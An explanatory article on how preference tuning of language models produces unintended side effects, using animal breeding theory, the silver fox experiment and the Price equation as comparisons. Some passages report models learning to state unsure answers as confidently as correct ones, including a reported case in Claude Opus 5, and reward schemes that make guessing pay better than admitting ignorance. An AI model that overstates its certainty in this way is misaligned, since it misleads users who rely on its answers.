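# Correlated side effects when preference tuning selects for some traits of a language model

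## What is preference tuning, and what counts as a side effect?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use it to make the model give answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including its warmth and its refusals of dangerous requests. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on the method, describes the stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

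Preference tuning can have side effects, which are changes in the model's behaviour that the developers did not aim for. For example, its answers to the same question may become more alike, or it may start to state wrong answers as firmly as right ones. Raters may still have rewarded these changes, which is one reason the cause of a side effect is often hard to identify.

### One prompt through the stages of training

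*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Later recipes extend the paper's three steps, which are imitation, a model of human preferences, and reinforcement learning.

Before any of those steps comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and sampling from those probabilities produces an answer. The model therefore has a distribution over answers to the pumpkin question, and two tries can produce different ones.

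A base model also continues text rather than replying to it. Given a question about the capital of France, in an example from the *RLHF Book*, it might carry on with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. GPT-3, the base model that Ouyang and colleagues started from, continued the pumpkin prompt by explaining that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. (They chose the prompt to illustrate mistakes, and they note that GPT-3 had no question-and-answer prompt to help it.)

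Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the examples are now questions with good replies, and only the reply tokens count toward the training loss. InstructGPT's examples covered about 13,000 prompts. Later recipes are larger. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented family of models, uses about a million examples at this stage, most of them machine-written. The resulting model will answer the pumpkin question as a question. It usually serves as the reference model, which preference tuning starts from and stays close to.

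The model next produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. For example, one answer might state flatly that the pumpkin will explode, while the other considers the weight of the ball and the ripeness of the pumpkin before concluding that the pumpkin will probably break apart. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Language models now do much of this rating, which Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, attributes to cost and to the variability of human judgement. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

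The two pumpkin answers differ in length, in directness and in how much they hedge, and the training data keep only which one won. A second model, the reward model, has to work out from many thousands of such choices what earns a win. It is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the reward *r*. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

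$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Any feature that helps predict those choices can therefore come to raise or lower the reward. If hedged answers tend to lose, the reward for hedging can fall even if no rater minded the hedging.

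In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward were the only constraint, this process would favour a single top-scoring answer to each prompt. It would also produce strange texts that the reward model scores too highly because it learned from ordinary answers.

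Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The penalty on an answer is positive when the tuned model gives it more probability than the reference model did, and the average penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety. The weight of the penalty is the KL strength, τ (many papers write β). Its inverse, λ = 1/τ, is the selection pressure, which sets how strongly reward reshapes the distribution of answers. For any given τ, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact formula, and the comparison with breeding depends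 on that formula.

InstructGPT's reply to the pumpkin question began with the claim that an accurate prediction was impossible. It then listed the factors involved and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues counted this as a mistake, because the pumpkin would almost certainly explode.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, instead derives the reward from the tuned model. Any tuned model is the best possible trade-off for some reward, which equals τ times the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore replace r_A and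 r_B in the formula with these scaled log ratios and train the language model directly on the rated pairs. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The goal is the same as before, including the KL strength, but the procedure needs much less compute. *Tulu 3* reports about 4 hours on one server node for a DPO run, compared with some 28 hours on two nodes for PPO, and uses DPO for its preference stage.

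Verifiable rewards differ from preference tuning, although the two often use the same training algorithms. They replace pairwise preferences with automated checks, so there is no need to train a reward model, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains. In *Tulu 3*, which gave the method its name, a program extracts the final number from a solution to a mathematics problem and compares it with the known answer. A match scores 10 points and anything else scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how the answer is phrased, so "I'm not certain, but I get 42" gets full marks if 42 is right. "I'm not sure", with no number, gets the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

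These stages no longer come in one fixed order. Tulu 3 trains on verifiable rewards after preference tuning. DeepSeek R1, a model that made such rewards famous, went through supervised fine-tuning, a long run on verifiable rewards, more supervised fine-tuning, and a final round that mixed verifiable rewards with preferences. According to the *RLHF Book*, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and their makers do not publish the full details.

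### Traits of one answer and traits of many

A trait is any measurable property of a model's behaviour, such as how often it hedges by qualifying a claim with "probably" or "I'm not sure". Hedging and length are answer-level traits, because one can score them on a single answer without looking at any other. The share of hedged answers in a sample of a thousand is also answer-level, because it is the average of a thousand separate scores.

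Diversity is the extent to which a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. It is a distribution-level trait, meaning that it exists only across many answers. If a model responds to a hundred requests for a joke with the same joke about atoms, each copy may be a good joke, but reading one copy won't reveal the repetition. Researchers use the term mode collapse for cases where a model's answers concentrate on a few kinds although many kinds would be acceptable.

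Calibration also has to be measured over many answers. It is the agreement between the confidence a model states or implies and how often the model is right. Among the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct.

Creativity is hard to assign to either of the two levels. A creative answer is original and good for its purpose, and a judge can rate a single short story on both counts. But originality is relative to other stories, so a plot that seems original on first reading seems less original once the model has produced it forty times.

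The difference matters because raters compare individual answers and the reward model scores one answer at a time. Training can therefore reward brevity directly. Nobody in the standard procedure looks at the hundred jokes together, so a loss of diversity must arise indirectly.

### Four explanations for one unwanted change

Suppose a model has stopped hedging. When asked when a little-known bridge opened, it used to reply that it thought 1912 but wasn't certain. After training, it replies "1912" as flatly as it answers everything else, and it is right no more often than before. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently even though it was unsure. At least four causes could explain this kind of behavior.

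Perhaps the raters rewarded the change itself, choosing the answer without the hedge when two answers had the same content. Comparing answers that differ only in the hedge would test this, and *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, compares hedged and direct answers in this way. Such a reward can take more than one form. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) distinguishes a preference for words that strengthen a claim, such as "certainly", from a dislike of words that weaken it, such as "perhaps". Tuning on the preference would fill a model's answers with emphasis, while tuning on the dislike would only make them plain.

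Preference tuning can also increase hedging by rewarding it directly. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward "epistemic humility". They suspect that the model hedged in the pumpkin example partly because raters favoured answers that hedged and the reward model learned that preference. If so, the remedy is to change the instructions to raters.

A second possibility is that the raters didn't care about hedging but did care about something correlated with it. For example, hedged answers may have been longer and the raters preferred short ones, or the model may have hedged mostly where it was wrong and the raters preferred correct answers. Selecting for brevity or accuracy would then also reduce hedging. Animal breeders call this a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait changes others. If this explanation is right, the preference for unhedged answers should disappear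 when the two answers match in length and accuracy. A developer could then protect hedging without changing the raters' preferences by adding pairs in which the hedged answer is also the short and correct one.

Strong selection can by itself remove a trait that raters barely notice. Suppose the reference model hedges in three answers out of ten, and noise in the comparisons leads the reward model to score plain answers a hundredth of a point higher. Under a heavy KL penalty, that difference hardly matters. With the penalty close to zero, the model does best by giving the top-scoring answer every time, so the hedged answers disappear. With a different batch of raters, the noise might have favored hedged answers, and the plain ones would have disappeared instead. When strong selection is the cause, the loss grows with selection pressure and depends little on what the raters liked. This explanation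 fits distribution-level traits best, since concentrating probability on a few answers reduces variety whichever answers they are. Song describes mode collapse in similar terms.

Finally, a training stage other than preference tuning may have reduced the model's hedging. The people who wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning may have skipped questions they could not answer, leaving the model few hedges to imitate. Or a later round of training with verifiable rewards may have taught the model to guess by giving no reward for "I'm not sure". Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot cannot distinguish these cases from the others, because the comparison combines the effects of all the stages. Separating them requires measuring hedging after each stage.

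The causes can also combine. Raters' slight dislike of hedging could be harmless under a strong KL penalty but eliminate hedging under a weak one. Blaming either the raters or the selection pressure would then be somewhat artificial, but trying to separate the causes is still worthwhile because their remedies differ enough.

### Why breeding is a natural comparison

Animal breeders have a version of the same problem. They choose which animals will reproduce by looking at a few traits, but those animals pass on their other traits too. In the first edition of *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin warned that anyone who keeps selecting for a peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the structure without meaning to, "owing to the mysterious laws of the correlation of growth". He noted that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth and that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, so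 a breeder who selects only for short beaks gets small feet as well.

In preference tuning, the population is the set of answers that a model could give to a prompt. Raters choose among answers, and those they prefer become more probable, much as animals chosen for breeding leave more offspring. Because the raters choose deliberately, breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on how far Darwinian ideas apply to AI, similarly argues for the word "domestication" on the grounds that people with foresight select for traits that suit them, such as docility and obedience.

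Darwin also warned that correlation between traits was "most imperfectly understood", and that quite different kinds of fact were easily confused under that name. Two traits may seem correlated only because an ancestor had both. Similarly, a chatbot's flat certainty could look like a side effect of preference tuning when it came from supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning left it unchanged.

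## How do breeders predict changes in traits they did not select?

Darwin could list traits that changed together, but he could not predict how much a pigeon's feet would shrink if a breeder kept selecting for short beaks. Quantitative genetics, the study of inheritance in measurable traits such as weight and milk yield, lets breeders predict the size of such changes. The predictions are usually good for a few generations and then get worse, for reasons the theory explains.

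### Selecting on one trait

Suppose the animals in a herd average 30 on some trait, and a breeder picks five parents that average 37. The difference of 7 is the selection differential, S. The offspring will probably average less than 37, because some of the parents' advantage came from good feed or luck, which they cannot pass on. The part of an animal's score that it does pass on is its breeding value. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from differences in breeding value. The expected change in the average from one generation to the next, called the response R, is then

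$$R = h^2 S$$

With a heritability of 0.3, the response is 2.1 and the offspring average 32.1. If the heritability is zero, the average doesn't change, however strongly the breeder selects. These calculations use the breeder's equation, which Lush popularised in 1937, according to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*.

The herd comes from Walsh's 2016 lecture notes, *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, which also account for parents having different numbers of offspring. The parent that scores 45 has one offspring, while the two weakest parents have five each. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring reduces the selection differential to 4.7 and the response to 1.4.

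Breeders often keep a fixed fraction of their animals. If the trait they select for follows a bell curve, the top 20% average 1.4 standard deviations above the population mean, and the top 5% average about 2.1.

### Adding a second trait

Now suppose a dairy breeder selects on milk yield and ignores everything else. The selected cows have above-average breeding values for yield. If breeding values for yield and for fat content are correlated, ordinary regression predicts one from the other. For selection on a trait X, the change in an ignored trait Y, its correlated response, is

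$$CR_Y = \frac{\text{cov}_A(X,Y)}{\sigma^2_A(X)}\,R_X = i_X\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_A\,\sigma_Y$$

The fraction is the covariance between the two breeding values divided by the variance of the breeding values for X. In the longer form, i is the selection differential in standard deviations, the h's are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y among the animals. The genetic correlation, r_A, is the correlation between the two breeding values and ranges from −1 to 1.

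In dairy records that Walsh analyses, the heritability is 0.23 for milk yield and 0.64 for fat content, and the genetic correlation between the two traits is −0.36. If these figures held, selection that raised the average yield by 1,000 kg would also lower the fat content by about 0.24 percentage points.

Breeders can't make this calculation from the correlation observed in the animals alone. Two traits may be correlated only because well-fed animals do well on both. The selected parents will then be above average on the ignored trait too, but their offspring won't be.

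A correlated response can be larger than a direct one. Walsh treats the growth of pine seedlings in a greenhouse and their growth in the field as two traits, with heritabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and a genetic correlation of 0.8. A forester who wants faster growth in the field would gain about 26% more by selecting in the greenhouse, where chance differences between plots of ground don't affect growth, than by selecting in the field. If the genetic correlation were 0.5, selecting in the greenhouse would gain about 21% less than selecting in the field.

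Selection experiments can also measure the genetic correlation. In one that Walsh reports, geneticists bred fruit flies from a single population into separate lines with many or few bristles on the abdomen, and others with many or few sternopleural bristles, which grow on the side of the thorax. In each of 25 generations, they kept 25 out of 100 flies of each sex. The two abdominal lines ended up differing by 31.0 abdominal bristles and 13.6 sternopleural ones. The two sternopleural lines differed by 35.5 sternopleural bristles and 11.1 abdominal ones. Multiplying the ratios 13.6/35.5 and 11.1/31.0 gives the square of the genetic correlation, so the correlation is 0.37. Estimating it from the resemblance between relatives takes less work but typically requires enormous samples to be precise.

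### Many traits at once

Selection usually acts on several traits together. Russell Lande's equation of 1979 covers that case:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta$$

The left side is the list of changes in the trait means. The G matrix is a table with the variance of each trait's breeding values on its diagonal and the covariances between traits everywhere else. The selection gradient, β, lists the effect of each trait on reproductive success with the other measured traits held constant. For two traits, the equation amounts to

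$$\Delta\bar{z}_1 = G_{11}\beta_1 + G_{12}\beta_2, \qquad \Delta\bar{z}_2 = G_{12}\beta_1 + G_{22}\beta_2$$

so each trait changes partly through selection on itself and partly through selection on the other.

Take an invented flock of hens in which trait 1 is the number of eggs a hen lays and trait 2 is the weight of an egg, both in arbitrary units. Let

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

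The zero means that the breeder doesn't care about egg weight. Egg number rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Egg weight changes by −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2, so the eggs get lighter although nobody was selecting on their weight. The genetic correlation is −0.4/√(1 × 0.5), or about −0.57. (A breeder can also select in a way that keeps egg weight constant, at some cost in egg number.)

### Separating direct from indirect selection

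The selection differential for a trait is the difference between the average for the hens the breeder kept and the average for the whole flock. It can be badly misleading if an observer who saw only which hens she kept uses it to work out which traits she wanted.

Suppose that well-fed hens lay more eggs and also heavier ones. The observed traits could then have a slightly positive covariance even though the genetic covariance is negative. Let P, the matrix of observed variances and covariances, have a variance of 2 for egg number, a variance of 1 for egg weight, and a covariance of 0.2. The selection differentials, S = Pβ, are then 1.0 for egg number and 0.1 for egg weight. The hens that the breeder kept lay slightly heavier eggs than average, so she appears to have selected for heavier eggs. Egg weight has a heritability of 0.5 in this flock, so the one-trait breeder's equation predicts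 that the daughters' eggs will be 0.05 heavier, but they will actually be 0.2 lighter.

The selection differential has this weakness because it equals the covariance between a trait and relative fitness (an animal's number of offspring divided by the average), an identity related to the Price equation. A trait can covary with fitness because it matters or because it accompanies something that matters. In 1983 Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a multiple regression of relative fitness on all the measured traits together. Its slopes are the selection gradient:

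$$\beta = P^{-1}S$$

Multiplying by the inverse of P removes the part of each trait's differential that is due to correlations with the other traits. For the hens, this recovers 0.5 and 0.

LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes a real case in wild finches. Biologists measured 634 medium ground finches in the Galápagos in 1976, and only 15% of them survived to 1977.

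| Trait | Selection differential (S) | Selection gradient (β) | Mean in 1976 | Mean in next generation (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.74 | 0.477 | 16.06 | 17.13 |
| Bill length | 0.54 | −0.144 | 10.63 | 10.95 |
| Bill depth | 0.36 | 0.528 | 9.21 | 9.70 |

Heavy birds with deep bills survived, and they tended to have long bills, so the survivors' bills were longer than average. A long bill itself did not help a bird survive and may have slightly lowered its chances. Bill length still increased in the next generation, because its genetic correlations with weight and bill depth are 0.95 and 0.9.

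The regression can separate only the traits that someone measured. If the biologists had recorded only bill length, its gradient would have come out positive, and they would have drawn the opposite conclusion about how bill length affected the same birds' survival.

A gradient also misses selection on combinations of traits. The biologist Edmund Brodie scored hundreds of young garter snakes for how striped they were and how often they reversed direction when fleeing, then released them. Neither trait predicted survival by itself. Snakes survived best if they were either striped and fled straight, or had few stripes and reversed often, according to LibreTexts. Detecting this pattern requires adding the product of the two traits to the regression.

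### Why genes tie traits together

One source of genetic correlation is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. If a gene variant makes hens lay more but smaller eggs, selecting for egg number will also favour smaller eggs.

The other source is linkage disequilibrium, in which variants of different genes occur together more often than they would by chance. If a farmer crosses a heavy white breed with a light brown one, variants for heaviness and whiteness will tend to occur in the same animals for the first few generations. Selecting heavy animals during that time will make the flock whiter, even if no gene affects both weight and colour.

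This association fades because recombination reshuffles the two parental sets of chromosomes when an animal makes eggs or sperm. For unlinked genes, such as those on different chromosomes, each generation of random mating halves the remaining association, so only about 3% is left after five generations. Genes close together on one chromosome take longer to separate. Recombination cannot undo pleiotropy, because the same gene affects both traits.

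Some processes, such as mate choice, keep renewing linkage disequilibrium. When females that prefer long-tailed males mate with them, their young inherit variants for long tails from one parent and for the preference from the other. As LibreTexts describes, selection for long tails then also strengthens the preference, even if no gene influences both.

The G matrix doesn't distinguish between the two sources, and predicting the next generation doesn't require that distinction. Walsh leaves open which source explains the fruit flies' bristles. To find out, a breeder could stop selecting, let the animals mate at random for several generations, and measure the correlation again. A genetic correlation of zero doesn't prove that separate genes control two traits. Every gene could affect both, with some pushing the traits in the same direction and others in opposite directions, so that the effects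 cancel.

### How long a prediction stays good

The breeder's equation strictly holds only for the first generation of selection in a previously unselected population, but in practice it usually works for several generations. It is most accurate when many genes each have a small effect, because selection then barely changes how common any one variant is.

The breeder's equation also requires a straight-line relationship between animals' breeding values and their observed traits. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, simulated a population whose breeding values formed two clusters, as they might after a cross between two breeds. The ratio of response to selection differential varied with the strictness of selection, whereas the equation predicts a constant ratio of h².

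Over longer periods, selection changes the G matrix by using up variance, and it can also reverse the sign of a correlation. Walsh gives an example with four genes and a breeder who selects for the sum of two traits, X and Y. Variants of genes A and D raise or lower both traits together, while variants of B and C raise one trait and lower the other. Selection soon leaves every animal with the favourable variants of A and D, so those genes no longer cause differences between animals. B and C stay variable because they hardly affect the sum. Nearly all the remaining genetic variation involves a trade-off between X and Y, so the genetic correlation becomes negative. If the breeder then selects for X alone, Y will fall.

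In a small population, genetic variants can also become common or disappear by chance, depending on which animals breed. This process, called genetic drift, can change a trait that selection has not affected, either directly or indirectly.

### The farm foxes

The best-known claim of a correlated response comes from Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness in 1959. Domestic animals of many species have floppy ears, curled tails or patchy coats, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that early farmers had selected for tameness and got these other traits along with it. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later led the work, described its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999).

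Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters tested each pup every month by offering it food while trying to stroke it. They did not train the foxes, so any increase in tameness would have to be genetic. In the years before 1999, typically no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females went on to breed. Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter. If that figure is the heritability and tameness follows a bell curve, the breeder's equation predicts a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, which is very fast. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups belonged to a "domesticated elite" that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. By 1999 the share was 70 to 80%.

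The side effects began to appear in about the eighth generation. White patches came first, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, and later by shorter legs and misaligned jaws. Tame foxes also matured about a month earlier, and after 12 generations their blood levels of stress hormone were little more than half those of a control group. But Trut called the new physical traits "still fairly rare", with most occurring in anywhere from a few foxes per 10,000 to a few per hundred.

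Belyaev's proposed explanation was essentially pleiotropy. He thought that genes controlling hormones and brain chemistry affect both an animal's temperament and the timing of its development. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes a later version involving the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that migrate through the body and help to form pigment, cartilage and parts of the face. Selecting for tameness might reduce the number of these migrating cells and so change all of those features at once.

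Trut also considered inbreeding as a cause, but ruled it out because the team had kept it low by bringing in foxes from other farms. Another possible cause was that strong selection on any complex trait upsets an animal's development. In that case, she argued, the side effects should depend on which mutations the founders happened to carry, and foxes from North America, for instance, would have developed completely different side effects.

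The foxes came from North America. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. Those farmers had deliberately selected for white markings. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur promoter, Leo Frank, holding a calm fox, and another shows a Canadian farm fox with white patches and a floppy ear. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), which has Trut among its authors, supports this history with genetic evidence. It found only North American maternal lineages in 369 farmed foxes, most of them consistent with an origin in eastern Canada.

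Trut had written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, and that some of the novel traits also occurred on commercial farms, at most a tenth as often. Retellings often left this out. Dugatkin, for example, describes the experiment as starting with what were effectively wild foxes.

Lord and colleagues count a trait as part of the syndrome only if it appears or quickly becomes more common when selection for tameness begins, is significantly more common in the selected population, and occurs more often in the tamer individuals within that population. None of the fox traits met all three criteria. White patches occurred in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, curled tails in 9% and 1%, and ears that were slow to stand up in 0.23% and 0.17%. The original reports gave no significance tests, and nobody had published data on whether the tamest foxes were more likely to have white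 patches. Both populations were also small enough for genetic drift to produce large differences.

The Canadian history does not by itself rule out a correlated response, because selection in Lande's equation acts on existing variation, so a side effect doesn't have to be a new trait. If white patches were genetically correlated with tameness, we would expect roughly the observed rise from 1% to 12%. But evidence for that correlation is missing, and the one relevant result from another species counts against it. A similar project bred rats for tameness, and the review *The domestication of the larynx* cites the unselected changes in their physiology and brain chemistry as support for Belyaev. But Lord and colleagues point out that when geneticists mapped the genes of tame rats, they found that white spotting and tameness were not inherited together.

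Defenders of the syndrome replied quickly. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, argued that the evaluation was inadequate, and Trut and colleagues also sent a letter. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020), in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, answered that the hypothesis was attractive but needed evidence. Wright and colleagues, in *Defining the domestication syndrome*, thought the three tests were too strict and accepted a small core of shared traits. But they agreed that there was little evidence that pleiotropy was the cause. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, maintained that the data were still insufficient to show that the syndrome exists. Even if Wright and colleagues are right, the foxes are weak evidence that selecting for tameness changes ears and coats through shared genes.

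The experiment still shows how fast selection can change a behaviour, and some of the changes in the foxes' physiology are probably connected with tameness. For instance, chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity, so their breeding season may have lengthened simply because they were less afraid.

The white patches are more useful as an example of how hard it is to identify the cause of a side effect. They may be genetically correlated with tameness, or they may have spread by chance in a small population under intense selection. The Canadian farmers had also selected for them earlier. The Siberian breeders may have favoured patched pups without realising it, because they knew which traits Belyaev expected and could see them while scoring the animals. Lord and colleagues also raise this risk.

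Comparing a tame fox with a wild one, like comparing a chatbot with its base model, shows the combined effect of everything that happened in between. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, measured 73 skulls from wild foxes and from selected and unselected farmed foxes. Relative to skull size, the wild foxes had about 7% more room for the brain than either farmed group, and slightly longer snouts. Selection for tameness cannot explain most of this difference, because the selected and unselected foxes barely differed.

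## Does the same arithmetic describe the training of a language model?

One part of breeding theory requires no genetics and applies to any population whose members have measurable traits and can become more or less common. A model's possible answers to a prompt are such a population. Most of a breeder's calculations, which concern inheritance, do not apply to them because answers do not reproduce.

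### The Price equation for one training step

Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge with a flat "1912" 70% of the time and with a hedged "1912" the other 30%. One training step changes these shares to 75% and 25%. The ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, ω, is about 1.07 for the flat answer and 0.83 for the hedged one. ω corresponds to an animal's relative fitness.

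In 1970 the geneticist George Price published a general equation for how the average of a trait changes in a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Let z(y) be the trait score of an answer y, for example 1 if it hedges and 0 if it doesn't, and let Δz(y) be any change in that answer's own score during the step. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
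\Delta\bar z &= \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y)\,[z(y)+\Delta z(y)] - \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\,z(y)\\
&= E[\omega z] - E[z] + E[\omega\,\Delta z]\\
&= \text{Cov}(\omega, z) + E[\omega\,\Delta z]
\end{aligned}$$

The averages E use the old probabilities, and the middle line replaces p_new with ω × p_old. The new probabilities sum to 1, so ω averages 1 and E[ωz] − E[z] is the covariance of ω and z. In the bridge example, E[ωz] is 0.25 and E[z] is 0.30, so the covariance is −0.05, which is the five-point fall in hedging.

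The covariance is the selection term. The rest, E[ωΔz], is the transmission term, which covers changes in the population's members themselves. In the herd from Walsh's notes, the selected parents averaged 37 against 30 for the whole herd, so the selection term was 7. Their offspring should average only 32.1, so the transmission term was −4.9, a loss that heritability is in effect a rule for predicting.

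An answer-level trait has no such loss. "I think it was 1912, but I'm not certain" is a hedged answer whichever version of the model writes it, so Δz is zero for every answer and the covariance accounts for the whole change. This requires the same prompts and scoring rule before and after the step.

For distribution-level traits such as entropy, the Price equation still holds, but the transmission term isn't zero. Entropy, a common measure of variety, is the average of −log p(y) over the model's answers. Each answer's score, −log p(y), depends on the model's probabilities, so it changes with every training step even though the text stays the same.

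### From reward to traits

The Price equation relates traits to ω, which nobody knows until the training step is over. Developers choose the reward, so a rule that relates traits to reward would be more useful. Such a rule requires an assumption about how training turns rewards into probabilities, usually that training reaches the best possible trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that trade-off in a few lines. For a single prompt, the ideal probabilities sum to 1 and maximise

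$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \tau\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that r(y) − τ log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for p(y), with λ = 1/τ, gives

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where Z(λ) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimization relies on the same formula, rearranged to express the reward in terms of the probabilities. Physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists used it well before language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

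When the pressure λ is 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. When λ is 0, the model is the same as the reference model. As λ goes to infinity, the model gives only the top-scoring answers among those the reference model could already produce (*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, 2026).

To find out what happens to a trait along the way, take the logarithm of the formula and differentiate with respect to λ. The derivative of log Z(λ) is the average reward, so

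$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log p_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \bar r_\lambda$$

An answer gains probability if its reward is above average and loses it otherwise. This is the replicator equation of population biology with λ in place of time. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) traces the equation from gene frequencies to reinforcement learning. Multiplying both sides by p(y)z(y) and summing over all answers gives the rule for any answer-level trait:

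$$\frac{d\bar z}{d\lambda} = \sum_y p_\lambda(y)\,[r(y)-\bar r_\lambda]\,z(y) = \text{Cov}_\lambda(z, r)$$

A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it tend to score well, and less common if they tend to score badly, regardless of why they score that way.

The covariance is taken over the answers of a model already tuned at pressure λ, so it changes as λ rises. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the rule to argue that lowering λ slows an unwanted change but isn't guaranteed to stop it.

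### Four kinds of answer

Suppose the reference model gives four kinds of answer to a prompt. The answers differ in whether raters approve of them and in whether they are conventional or unusual.

| | Conventional | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (reward 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rejected (reward 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Unusual answers make up 40% of all answers, and the average reward is 0.5. Since 10% of answers are both unusual and approved, the covariance of "unusual" with reward is 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1. Tuning should therefore make unusual answers rarer.

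At λ = 1 the approved answers gain a factor of 2.72 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Their combined share goes from 0.50 to 0.73. The share of unusual answers falls from 0.40 to 0.31, slightly less than the drop of 0.1 that the starting covariance would suggest. Higher pressures give the following:

| Selection pressure (λ) | Share approved | Share unusual | Covariance of "unusual" with reward |
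|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.079 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.25 | −0.042 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.003 |

The covariance shrinks because nearly all answers end up with the same reward, leaving little to select on. Breeders see a similar effect when selection uses up genetic variance. The share of unusual answers cannot fall below 0.20, because one in five approved answers is unusual and the formula doesn't change the proportions among answers with equal rewards. Approved unusual answers become more common, rising from 0.10 to nearly 0.20 as a share of all answers.

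That floor depends on the rewards being exactly equal, though. If the reward model gave approved conventional answers 1.1 instead of 1, the share of unusual answers would hardly change at λ = 1, where it would be 0.29, but it would drop to about 0.03 at λ = 20.

The example also can't show what the raters disliked. They may have rejected answers for being unusual, or for containing factual errors, which happened to be more frequent in unusual answers. Both cases produce the same table of rewards and the same loss of unusual answers. The covariance with reward corresponds to a breeder's selection differential, and both are weak evidence of what someone selected for.

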